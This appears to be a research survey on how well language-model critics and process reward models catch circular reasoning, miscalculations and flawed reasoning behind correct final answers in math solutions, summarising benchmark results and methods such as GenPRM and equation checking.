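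Some valid arguments only look circular. A proof by induction assumes the claim for $k$ to prove it for $k+1$, but these are different statements. Each case depends on the one before it, back to the starting case, so no case depends on itself.

### Loops in disguise

A solution can restate its goal in other words and then use it as a reason. For example, a solver asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes might write that the list never ends because every prime is followed by a larger one. That reason is true, so a critic that checks facts will accept it. To object, the critic has to recognize that the reason restates the claim and needs the same proof.

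A solution can also cite a theorem that is equivalent to the goal. In 1663 the mathematician John Wallis tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from the other axioms of geometry. He assumed that every triangle has copies of any size with the same angles. Given the other axioms, this is true only if the parallel postulate is. The wording of the assumption doesn't show this, so a critic has to know how the two statements are related.

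A proof can cite a theorem equivalent to its goal without being circular, if that theorem has a proof that doesn't use the goal. The citation may still skip the work that the problem was meant to test. A critic that cannot tell circular citations from sound ones will either accept some circular proofs or reject some sound ones.

### Three meanings of "circular"

Papers on language models use "circular" for three different things, and only begging the question makes a proof invalid.

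*PRMBench*, by Song and colleagues, counts any return to an earlier step as circular logic. Such a return begs the question only if the solution had assumed the step and then treats the return as a proof of it; if the step was already proved, the return is merely redundant. The category's scores (52.9 for PRMs, 62.0 for proprietary models and 81.7 for people) therefore only partly measure the ability to detect begging the question.

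About 27 percent of the steps in this category are labeled flawed, so a critic that accepted every step would score about 42. Proprietary models flagged only 46.1 percent of the flawed steps, and PRMs only 35.6 percent. The PRM figure falls to about 29 percent without the two Skywork models, whose published scores conflict.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged 22.8 percent of the flawed steps in this category, but only 5.4 percent of merely redundant steps. This suggests that some of the loops GPT-4o wrote may contain real logical faults and not just wasted effort, but the labels don't show how many of those faults are begging the question.

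*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in its title to describe a model getting stuck repeating itself. Its LoopBench benchmark has 700 problems of kinds that tend to cause this, including long square root calculations and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Some models repeated strings of digits, and others whole sentences. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model from early 2025, got stuck on 62.0 percent of the problems, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning on got stuck on 4.7 percent.

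This kind of circularity is easy to detect. In the two models that Duan and colleagues examined closely, simple classifiers using only the models' internal activations distinguished looping text from normal text with at least 99 percent accuracy. A reader can also see the repetition on the page. The L'Hôpital solution, by contrast, is three lines long and contains no repetition.

Duan and colleagues also found that models often repeated the same ideas in different words before they began to repeat sentences exactly. This resembles restating the goal of a proof, but a critic cannot treat rewording as an error in itself, because good proofs often rephrase the goal before proving it.

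### Do critics catch it in proofs?

Human graders do find begging the question in models' proofs. In *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), seven evaluators with olympiad medals or doctoral-level training labelled the fallacies in solutions to IMO Shortlist problems from 2009 to 2023. Begging the question was one of six types, and it was more common in geometry than in algebra, combinatorics or number theory. The researchers say this is because more geometry problems can be solved with logical statements and no algebra. Diagrams may also contribute, since they can make the fact to be proved look obvious.

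The same team then asked five models, all from early 2025 or before, to judge flawed solutions from this collection alongside correct ones from an online forum. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 48 percent of the correct solutions and 43 percent of the flawed ones. OpenAI's o1 accepted 31 percent of the correct solutions and 39 percent of the flawed ones, so its approval was slight evidence that a solution was flawed. The forum solutions may have been terser than the models' own, which could explain some of the rejections. Mahdavi and colleagues don't break these results down by fallacy, so we can't tell from them whether circular solutions were harder to judge than others.

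In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a critic to grade ten models' proofs for 200 problems and sort the failures into ten types of error. One type was using the conclusion, or an equivalent of it, as an explicit or hidden premise. In one example from the paper, Gemini caught a circular proof written by the same version of Gemini, so a model can sometimes detect this error in its own work.

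A single example can't establish a catch rate, though, and human graders checked only Gemini's pass-or-fail verdicts, so nobody confirmed that it named the right error. When Gemini disagreed with the human graders, it was usually too strict. It would mark a proof as incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem, even when the proof used it correctly, because the proof had not started from first principles. A critic with that habit would catch some proofs that cite a theorem equivalent to what they set out to prove, but only because it tends to reject unfamiliar theorems in general.

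The critic's instructions can also name the fallacy. One judge prompt in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) lists "assuming what needs to be proven" among the errors to look for. Guo and colleagues similarly told the models that wrote the proofs to reflect on specific types of error, but found that this did not solve the problem.

Gonzalez and colleagues report that experts penalise circular reasoning in university proofs. The model judges tend to credit each valid statement separately, which is especially unsuited to circular proofs because every statement in them may be valid. In the graph theory problem where solvers forgot to require a connected graph, some also assumed the one-to-one correspondence they were supposed to verify. Gonzalez and colleagues also cite Guo and colleagues as finding that circular reasoning is a primary weakness of frontier models. In their own summary, Guo and colleagues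 instead stress faulty single steps, premises that don't exist and incomplete proofs.

None of these tests isolates begging the question, and there seems to be no published figure for the rate at which critics catch it. A good test would use pairs of nearly identical proofs in which a key fact depends on the conclusion in one proof and has independent support in the other.

### Seeing a contradiction where there is only a loop

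*Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) used pairs of this kind, but for logic puzzles. In one puzzle, A says that B's statement is true, B says that C's is false, and C says that A's is false and B's is true. The truth of each statement depends on another's, in a loop, but the puzzle has exactly one consistent solution, in which A and B are right and C is wrong.

Bae built 56 circular systems, each with four to six statements and a single solution. Each had a twin with the same solution, in which constants replaced the references that closed the loop, so that a reader could work out the values one after another. Four open models had to classify a given statement as true, false or undetermined, or the whole system as inconsistent. They answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often for the circular systems than for their twins, and this answer was always wrong. They answered 32 percent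 of the circular systems correctly and 72 percent of the twins.

The effect was 57.1 points for Gemma-2-9B, 43.8 for Llama-3.3-70B, and 11.6 for each of the other two models. For one of those two, Llama-3.2-11B, it was not statistically significant.

The greater difficulty of circular puzzles doesn't fully explain the result. Bae also rewrote each system as a list of constraints that never mentions truth. The models got only 18 percent of these versions right, yet labelled them inconsistent 36.4 percentage points less often than the circular versions. The models seem to treat an unresolved loop as a sign of contradiction. This tendency helps when a system has no solution. The models recognised 64 percent of such systems in the original wording, but only 16 percent when they were written as constraints.

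These were fairly small models solving puzzles after brief reasoning, so the result may not carry over to strong critics of proofs. But it does suggest that critics could overreact to circularity as well as miss it. Mathematics contains many harmless loops of this kind. For example, let $I = \int e^x \sin x\,dx$. Integrating by parts twice gives

$$I = e^x \sin x - e^x \cos x - I$$

The unknown integral $I$ reappears on the right, but the equation follows from integration by parts and doesn't assume any value for $I$. Moving $I$ to the left and halving gives $I = \frac{1}{2}e^x(\sin x - \cos x)$, up to a constant. No statement in the argument relies on itself, so a critic that objects whenever an unknown reappears would wrongly reject this solution.

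### Listing what each step relies on

Circular reasoning can be seen as a loop of dependencies between steps, so a critic could try to detect it by mapping those dependencies. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that does part of this. For each step, a language model tries to list exactly the earlier steps needed to verify it. The model then checks the step's logic using only those premises, so that the rest of the solution doesn't interfere. Finally, a program traces the dependencies to find steps that are sound in themselves but rest on an earlier mistake.

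On school and competition problems, the method raised accuracy in classifying steps by 6 to 16 points in most comparisons. For grade-school problems, the table shows how often two models from 2024 correctly classified each kind of step in solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

| Model and context | Correct steps | New errors | Sound steps resting on an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
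| Llama 3.1 70B, listed premises | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, listed premises | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The largest gains are for steps that rest on an earlier error. The program finds these steps automatically once the model has flagged that error. The gains for new errors are 14 points for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o. False alarms also increased, especially on competition problems, where Llama's accuracy on solutions with the right answer fell from 96.2 to 77.9 percent and GPT-4o's from 98.6 to 91.8 percent. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B became less accurate overall on the same problems. The reference labels came mostly from another model, o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found problems with the error labels in five.

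Mukherjee and colleagues did not design the method to find circular arguments, and its graph can never contain a loop, because a step's premises must come earlier in the solution. The method might still expose a step that restates the goal. In the solution about primes, no earlier step supports the claim that a larger prime always follows, so a critic could flag it as unproved. But the method would probably miss the circularity in the L'Hôpital solution, since the derivative of sine is background knowledge and needs no earlier step.

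To catch that loop, a critic would also have to list the outside facts that a solution uses and what their proofs rely on. A program can easily search the finished graph for loops, but drawing the right arrows is harder because many theorems have several proofs, and only some of those may use the goal. Lean avoids the problem by letting a theorem use only axioms and results that the system has already accepted. Ordinary mathematical writing seldom states which results come first, so the critic has to work out which facts the solution may take for granted.

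## Do critics recompute calculations or only read them?

A wrong calculation takes less insight to find than a missing case or hidden circular reasoning, because redoing it gives a different result. But a critic that only reads the step may accept it, since a wrong number can look as plausible as the right one.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, give an example from a solution by a 2024 model:

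$$\sqrt[3]{4}+\sqrt[3]{2}+1 \approx 3.31758$$

The true value is about 3.847. Both cube roots lie between 1 and 2, so the sum lies between 3 and 5. The wrong value is also in that range, and it has five decimal places, like a calculator's output. To find the error, a critic has to work out the roots (about 1.587 and 1.260) or use some algebra. For instance, multiplying the sum by $\sqrt[3]{2}-1$ gives exactly 1, so the sum is $1/0.25992$, or about 3.847.

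A dropped term can be equally hard to see. Suppose a solution expands a product like this:

$$(x+2)(x^2+3x+5) = x^3+5x^2+5x+10$$

Suppose a solution expands $(x+2)(x^2+3x+5)$ as $x^3+5x^2+5x+10$. The result is a cubic, as it should be, and its first and last terms are correct, but it leaves out $2 \times 3x$, so the third term should be $11x$. If the next line substitutes $x = 1$ into the expansion and gets 21, it is consistent with the line above. The original product is 27 at $x = 1$, but a critic that only compares neighbouring lines will never calculate that value.

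### Comparing numbers without adding them

Some small language models check sums in roughly this way. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four open models short word problems with worked solutions, and had each model complete a closing statement on whether the solution was valid. In some solutions the sum was wrong but the final answer was right, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." In others the final answer repeated the wrong sum, so Jane had 16 apples.

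Each flawed solution had a correct twin, and a model scored only if it judged both correctly. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model | Only the sum is wrong | Same wrong number in sum and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 41.0% |

All four models got every sum right when they had to produce the result themselves, so Qwen2.5-Math could add 5 and 8. It almost always detected when two numbers disagreed, but hardly ever when both were wrong in the same way.

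Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads that bring in information from earlier in the text. The team found what they call consistency heads in the lower and middle layers. These heads respond strongly when the digits of the sum match those of the final answer.

To test whether these heads affect the verdict, the team ran the models on solutions that contained the same error in two places, but replaced the attention patterns of some consistency heads with patterns from solutions where the numbers disagreed. Replacing the patterns in two to six heads made each model much better at catching the errors. The replacement patterns were more than three times their normal strength, so the test shows that the heads can control the verdict but may exaggerate how much they normally do.

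The models seem to compute the correct sum too late to use it for catching errors. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the correct sum from a model's internal state. In most of the models, it succeeded only in the higher layers, after the heads had compared the digits. Adding the state of layer 22 to layer 1 in Qwen2.5-1.5B raised the model's accuracy on the repeated errors by about 81 points. Phi-3-Mini was the only model whose middle layers already held much information about the sum, and it was also the best at catching repeated errors, which fits this explanation but is evidence from only one model.

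These were small models adding single-digit numbers and giving one-word verdicts. A generative critic can get around the problem by writing "5 + 8 = 13" before giving its verdict. The 13 is then part of the text, so even the lowest layers can use it when the model produces the next word. A PRM that scores a step in a single pass cannot do this, so it may share the weakness, but Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test any PRMs.

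A model can also hold information about the right sum while it writes a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had Gemma 2 2B add three-digit numbers. Their probes recovered the first digit of the correct sum more than 90 percent of the time, on a dataset in which half of the model's answers were wrong. Other probes predicted whether the model was about to make a mistake, also with over 90 percent accuracy.

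The numbers to be added were already readable at layer 5, but the correct sum became readable only much later. A probe that did the addition itself would have found the sum at layer 5, so this probe needed something the model computed in between. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model probably holds partial, noisy information about the sum rather than a clean copy.

They also used the probes to choose which steps the model should redo in simple word problems. This corrected up to 11 percent of the wrong steps without spoiling any correct ones. The method needs access to the internal state of the model that wrote the solution, so a critic that sees only the text cannot use it.

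### Recomputing in words and in code

The most direct remedy is for the critic to redo the step, either in words or by writing and running a short program, and then compare its result with the original.

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained critics to recompute calculations as well as read them. For each step, GenPRM writes an analysis, then Python code to check the step. A separate program runs the code and adds the output to the critic's text, and the critic then gives its verdict. The training examples came from a larger model, QwQ-32B, which often reconsidered when its code and analysis gave different results.

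The team tested several versions of the 7B critic on *ProcessBench*, taking a majority vote over eight attempts for the versions that write analysis or code. The scores are averages over the four datasets.

| Training | What the critic writes before its verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Nothing | 60.0 |
| Code only | Code, which nobody runs | 64.2 |
| Code only | Code, with its output | 69.6 |
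| Analysis and code | Analysis | 79.3 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis and code, which nobody runs | 79.9 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis and code, with its output | 80.5 |

Running the code added 5.4 points for a critic with no other analysis, but only 0.6 points for one that had already reasoned in words. On grade-school problems, the full critic scored 81.0 with or without running the code. Most of the improvement over giving only a verdict therefore came from the written analysis.

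Despite this result, running code may still help critics catch miscalculations. *ProcessBench* mixes all kinds of error, and code can do little about a bad choice of method or a missing case, so a large gain on wrong calculations could show up as only a small gain overall. The 7B critic may also have already been good at the arithmetic in these problems.

Code can introduce errors too. *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (2025) applied the same approach to questions about tables. Reviewers looked at 60 steps on which the critic gave different verdicts with and without code. The verdict with code was right 43 times and wrong 17 times, so code helped on balance but made more than a quarter of these verdicts wrong. The trained critics were also unreliable on kinds of data absent from their training.

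### Substituting numbers into equations

A program can also check equations without a language model. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) do this while a model is still writing its solution. Their checker evaluates both sides of each completed equation with SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics. If the equation contains variables, the checker substitutes sample values.

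In the faulty expansion above, $x = 1$ gives 27 on the left and 21 on the right, so the check fails. The system then discards anything the model wrote after that line, adds a note that the two sides differ (but not the correct result), and lets the model continue.

The team tested this on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics:

| Model | Right answers without checks | Right answers with checks |
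|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% |

Each check took about 25 milliseconds, and the models wrote only 6 to 7 percent more text. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points on solutions in which the checker had found a failed equation, and hardly changed on the rest.

Depending on the model, the checker found an equation that failed its check in 22 to 72 percent of the wrong solutions from the unaided runs. In the rest, the errors may have been in the prose, the choice of method, or equations that the checker couldn't evaluate.

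A failed check doesn't always mean the step is wrong, because the checker ignores the problem statement. Suppose a problem gives $a + b = 1$, and the solution contains the correct step $a^2 + b^2 = 1 - 2ab$. A checker that substitutes $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ gets 13 on the left and −11 on the right, so it rejects the step.

Elimelech and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but their checker flagged more than half of Qwen3-30B's answers when only 37.6 percent were wrong. It must therefore have flagged many solutions with right answers. Some of those flags were probably false alarms, and others were probably real slips that the model later corrected or that didn't affect the answer.

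A single value at which the two sides differ refutes an identity, but agreement at a few values seldom proves one. Both sides of the faulty expansion equal 10 at $x = 0$, but they differ by $6x$, so any other value would expose the error. For polynomials in general, a random value from a wide range will nearly always reveal a difference, because two different polynomials can share only a limited number of points, as explained earlier. Other functions can be harder to check. For example, $\sqrt{x^2}$ equals $x$ for every positive number, so testing only positive values would never reveal that the two differ for negative ones.

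### When the wrong line never reaches the code

Sheng and colleagues, whose judges for inequality problems were mentioned earlier, also built a judge for numerical calculations. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, picks out the numerical equations in a solution and writes Python code to test them. The code can check only the equations that the model picks out.

The numerical judge was the weakest of the team's five, with an accuracy of 71 percent. The published rates imply that it caught only about 10 of the 32 solutions in which people had found a numerical error, while passing 46 of the 47 others. (This assumes that the rates treat a solution without numerical errors as the positive case. That is very likely, because under the opposite reading the judge would have flagged most solutions, and it flagged only 6.8 percent in the main test.) With o3-mini in place of GPT-4.1 mini, the judge appears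 to have passed every solution.

For example, it missed an error in a solution that gave $0.4 + 0.0294 + 1.6$ as 3.1294 instead of 2.0294. Running the sum in Python would have exposed the error, but the language model had extracted only one equation from the solution, a different one.

The judge's instructions leave further gaps. They exclude symbolic manipulation, so the faulty expansion would go unchecked. They also exclude approximate equations, including the cube-root line as Wang and colleagues print it. And they suggest treating any two numbers that differ by less than 0.01 as equal, which would allow $\pi = \frac{22}{7}$.

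Even the example that Sheng and colleagues use to illustrate the judge contains a dropped term. The solution claims that

$$3 + \frac{27}{27} + \frac{2}{3} = 4$$

The left-hand side is actually $4\frac{2}{3}$. The code printed beneath the equation tests only whether $3 + \frac{27}{27}$ equals 4, so it returns "true". This may be a mistake in preparing the example, but a critic that leaves out a term when translating a line into code would accept a false equation in the same way.

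Sheng and colleagues report that miscalculation was the rarest of the four reasoning flaws they looked for, affecting 6.8 percent of model-written solutions on average. The true figure is probably a good deal higher, because the judge missed about two thirds of the numerical errors that people found.

### The right answer to the wrong sum

Suppose a jacket costs \$80 after a 20 percent discount, and a problem asks for the original price. A solution adds 20 percent back and writes $80 \times 1.2 = 96$. Code confirms that the product is 96, but 20 percent off \$96 leaves \$76.80, not \$80. The multiplication is correct, but the solution should have divided by 0.8 instead, which gives an original price of $80 / 0.8 = 100$ dollars.

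A critic that takes its formula from the solution will repeat this mistake, however carefully it recomputes. To catch it, the critic has to set up the calculation from the problem statement. But a critic that sets up the problem wrongly may reject a correct solution, as Zhou and colleagues found with hard problems.

*VeryTrace* (2026) uses a program to recompute each computing step from the values in the previous step, and a language model to judge assumptions and deductions. In the jacket problem, the program would accept the product, and only the language model could flag the choice to multiply by 1.2. A program that takes its inputs from the previous step will also accept a calculation that starts from a wrong number.

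*SCI-PRM* (2026) is a critic for scientific reasoning whose training is meant to cover the choice of calculation. To label steps that use a tool such as Python, its developers run the code and have a language model assess whether the tool suited the task and received accurate inputs. This helps with errors like the one about the jacket, but it again depends on a language model's judgment.

### How much of the weakness remains in 2026?

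The strongest models probably miss few errors when the calculation is short and written out. Frontier judges tested in September 2026 were good at catching planted sign errors. Unlike the small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied, they can reason at length before giving a verdict.

Weaker critics still struggle with simple algebra. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models on step-by-step solutions of linear equations. Models without special training often did well on solutions in the standard form, but failed to locate the first invalid step when a solution took a legitimate but less common approach. Those models may have been comparing each solution with a familiar procedure instead of checking whether each line followed from the last. Majority voting could make such systematic mistakes worse.

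Recent tests of whole proofs add little evidence on this point. Ospanov and colleagues count only 8 computational slips among the 77 injected errors listed for Trojan-Bench, too few for a reliable catch rate. Errors in long calculations, or in calculations that a solution leaves partly unwritten, are harder to plant and label than a flipped sign, and critics' success on sign errors may not extend to them.

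## Does a correct final answer hide bad reasoning from a critic?

A solution can contain any of the errors described so far and still end in the right answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, gave several models a problem that asks how many pairs of positive real numbers $(a,b)$ satisfy

$$(1+2a)(2+2b)(2a+b)=32ab$$

Exactly one pair works, $a=\frac12$ and $b=1$. Claude Sonnet 4 found it by trial, reported that other values had failed, and concluded that there were no more. A complete solution has to rule out every other pair, which the AM–GM inequality does. It gives $1+2a\ge2\sqrt{2a}$, $2+2b\ge4\sqrt{b}$ and $2a+b\ge2\sqrt{2ab}$. Multiplying the three shows that the left side is at least $32ab$, with equality only when $2a=1$ and $b=1$.

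A program that compares final answers would give both solutions full marks. A step-level critic should accept the second and reject the first.

### How often it happens

In *ProcessBench*, the share of correct answers that had flawed reasoning rose with difficulty, from 3.5 percent on the easiest problems to 18.8 percent on MATH (a set of competition problems), 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench, and 51.8 percent on the hardest problems. Zheng and colleagues found this increase for every model that wrote the solutions.

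As early as 2022, Google researchers manually checked a sample of correct answers from Minerva, their model for quantitative problems, and estimated that about 8 percent had flawed reasoning.

*Right Is Not Enough* reports higher rates for two reasoning models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Graduate students with competition experience checked solutions to 146 problems with a final answer. The counts of sound solutions below are calculated from the published percentages.

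| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models answered 80.1 percent of the problems correctly but gave sound reasoning for only 39.7 percent. The paper's text says that 57.7 percent of the solutions sampled from OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset, contain flaws. This looks like a mistake, since the paper's table gives 57.7 percent as the share of correct answers with *sound* reasoning.

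These rates also depend on what counts as a flaw. Wang and colleagues let their annotators ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, whereas Mang and colleagues counted them. Differences in rates between papers may therefore reflect different standards as much as different models.

### Six ways to be right for the wrong reason

Mang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, then collected 680 of its solutions to 170 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways the solutions had reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Four annotators then revised the list and classified the solutions.

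| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked precondition | Dividing by $x$ without checking that $x \ne 0$, when the solution happens to be $x=2$ | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in $\frac{16}{64}$ to get $\frac14$ | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing $n=1,2,3$ and concluding that a rule always holds | 21 |
| "Miracle step" | Jumping from confused work to the correct result without a derivation | 21 |
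| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one happens to be | 18 |
| Harmless error | Finding $x=-5$ instead of $5$, when the question asks for $\lvert x\rvert$ | 15 |

Unchecked preconditions, generalisations from a few cases and unverified assumptions make up 73 of the 131 errors. In all three, the solution relies on a claim that may well be true without establishing it. A critic that only looks for false statements would tend to miss these errors.

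Coincidences can be equally hard to see. In one problem, each round reflects a point in the $x$-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the $y$-axis. After six rounds the point is at $(-7,-1)$, and the task is to find where it started. The model undid one reflection or move at a time but counted each as a whole round, so it stopped after undoing two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer, because each round sends $(x,y)$ to $(-x,-y+2)$, so two rounds return every point to where it started.

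Every coordinate in that solution follows correctly from the one before. Only the labels are wrong, because the model called a point $S_5$ after undoing just a third of a round. With four rounds instead of six, the same method would have given $(-7,3)$, when the correct answer is $(-7,-1)$. A critic could find the error by rereading the definition of a round, but not by checking the arithmetic or the answer.

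Stronger models make such errors too. Mang and colleagues gave 32 questions to four leading models of 2025 and had people check the solutions. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

These rates are not typical, because the team chose only questions where flawed reasoning was known to lead to the right answer. The small Qwen model had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always with flawed reasoning. The larger models also answered each question only once, and o4-mini's solutions were so brief that annotators sometimes struggled to tell whether a step was wrong or just left out.

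### Do models remember the answers?

A miracle step doesn't show where the correct result came from. Mang and colleagues tested whether the small model could produce answers without any reasoning. They had it write only a final answer, used a search procedure to collect its 64 most probable answers, and checked whether the correct one was among them.

The correct answer was among the model's 64 attempts for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the dataset. Answers to the AIME, an American competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one only 6.4 percent of the time. The correct answer appeared for 83 percent of problems where the model had made a miracle step, compared with 63 percent for the other types of flawed solution.

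Mang and colleagues suggest that memory is a significant contributor. A model that saw the question and its answer during training might recall the answer when its derivation fails. The test fits this explanation but, as they acknowledge, cannot confirm it. The comparison may also rest on few cases, since the annotators counted only 21 miracle steps.

One of the published examples suggests educated guessing instead. A 2024 AIME problem asks how many whole numbers up to 2024 have a certain property, and the answer is 809, about two fifths of 2024. The model's candidates included 1012 (half of 2024), 1518 (three quarters), 506 (a quarter), 675 (about a third) and 1350 (about two thirds). A model could produce that list by trying simple fractions, without having seen the answer.

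Either way, a critic built on a similar model might also assign the right answer a high probability before reading the derivation, and so accept the jump too easily. Mang and colleagues did not test this.

### When the training labels come from final answers

The final answer also determines the labels that many PRMs learn from. Human step labels are expensive, so developers often derive labels from continuations instead, a method called Monte Carlo estimation. A language model takes a partial solution that ends with the step in question and completes it several times. A program then counts how many of these continuations reach the known right answer.

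Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight continuations per step. A "soft" label is the share that succeed. A "hard" label marks the step as correct if at least one succeeds. If each continuation independently has probability $q$ of reaching the right answer, the hard label is "correct" with probability

$$1-(1-q)^8$$

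The values of $q$ below are invented to show what this does to three kinds of step.

| Step | $q$ | Average soft label | Chance of a "correct" hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, but the flaw cannot change the answer | 95% | 0.95 | Almost 100% |
| Flawed, but continuations sometimes recover | 10% | 0.10 | 57% |
| Valid, on a problem that the model rarely solves | 5% | 0.05 | 34% |

The unchecked division by $x$ in the first section is of the first kind if the problem asks only for the largest solution. Nearly every continuation then reaches the correct answer, so the flawed step gets almost the highest possible label. Continuations can also recover by correcting the mistake, making a second one that cancels it, or recalling the answer, but the original step is still invalid. The valid step on the hard problem, by contrast, gets the lowest label of the three.

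A stricter threshold would not solve this, because it would reject more valid steps on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues found that their PRMs got worse as they required more of the eight continuations to succeed.

They also compared PRMs trained on three sources of labels. One was trained on continuation labels for 860,000 solutions, another on a language model's verdicts on the same solutions, and a third on 264,000 human-labelled examples in PRM800K. The middle column below shows how often each PRM picked a solution with the right answer from eight candidates, averaged over seven datasets.

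| Source of labels | Right answers picked | *ProcessBench* score |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model's verdicts | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two rankings are exactly opposite, although the three PRMs differ only slightly in picking right answers, and a plain majority vote (66.2 percent) did better than all of them. The human labels cover different solutions, so the first two rows give the fairest comparison.

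The PRM trained on continuation labels did worst on hard problems, which is consistent with the calculation above. On grade-school problems it scored 74.0, ahead of the 68.2 for the one trained on human labels. On OlympiadBench it scored 19.4 against 50.7, locating only 12.7 percent of the errors and accepting only 41.3 percent of the sound solutions.

### How much does a right answer hide?

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often PRMs found the first error in *ProcessBench* solutions whose final answers were right. Most open PRMs found fewer than half of these errors. This result alone does not show that the right answers hid the errors, because the same PRMs also miss many errors in solutions with wrong answers.

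Zhang and colleagues give catch rates for all flawed solutions and for those with right answers, which lets us calculate the rates for those with wrong answers and compare the two groups directly. The table averages the three harder datasets and leaves out the grade-school set, which has only seven flawed solutions with right answers.

| PRM | Training labels | Errors located, wrong answer | Errors located, right answer |
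|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Continuations | 11.5% | 5.0% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Continuations | 13.7% | 10.4% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Continuations | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Labels for whole solutions | 30.2% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Continuations checked by a language model | 60.3% | 57.5% |
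| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations checked by a language model | 69.4% | 67.9% |

Every PRM had more trouble finding errors when the final answer was right, but the difference was usually small. The PRMs would probably have missed most of those undetected errors even if the final answer had been wrong.

How much a correct final answer hides bad reasoning seems to depend on the labels a PRM was trained on. A correct answer reduced the catch rate by more than half for the first PRM and by about a quarter for EurusPRM, but by 5 percent or less for the three PRMs whose labels came from people or had a second check. The first PRM and the human-labelled one started from the same 7B model, so the base model does not explain the difference between them. These PRMs score a step using only the text up to that point, so their training labels can affect its score but a later answer cannot.

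For the second check, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the continuation labels and a language model's verdicts agreed on where the first error was. In one experiment this removed about 60 percent of the solutions, yet the PRM trained on the rest found errors much better than one trained on all the continuation labels.

Some PRMs also base much of their rating on the answer. When developers multiply the step scores to rate a solution, the lowest score affects the rating most. Four PRMs, including Math-Shepherd and Skywork-7B, gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40 percent of solutions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such PRMs have shifted from judging the process to judging the outcome.

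Multiplying the scores makes little sense for such PRMs. If a solution has a 50 percent chance of success after each of three steps, the product is 12.5 percent, but the chance of success is still 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on continuation labels selected correct answers more often when they used only the last step's score. However, this method ignores the scores of the earlier steps.

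This may also help explain why Song and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between how well seven PRMs find flawed steps and how well they pick right answers. Math-Shepherd was the worst of the seven at finding errors and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was the best, yet Math-Shepherd picked right answers slightly more often (74.3 percent against 73.4 percent). A PRM that learned to predict success can be good at choosing answers without being good at finding errors.

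### Critics that know the answer is right

Generative critics can read the whole solution, including the answer, before judging any step. Wang and colleagues tested three models from 2024 on solutions with correct final answers, and even GPT-4o, the strongest, was poor at identifying those with flawed reasoning.

A stronger critic did much better, even though its prompt included the right answer. Mang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each problem, the standard answer and a solution that reached it. The prompt listed the six types of flaw and asked Gemini to explain how any bad reasoning had still led to the right answer. Gemini caught 295 of the 304 solutions that people judged flawed. It also rejected 93 of the 555 sound ones, so about a quarter of its rejections were wrong.

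So knowing that the final answer is correct doesn't necessarily make a strong critic lenient, at least when it is prompted to look for flaws anyway. But the solutions came from 4B models, and stronger models' errors may be harder to catch.

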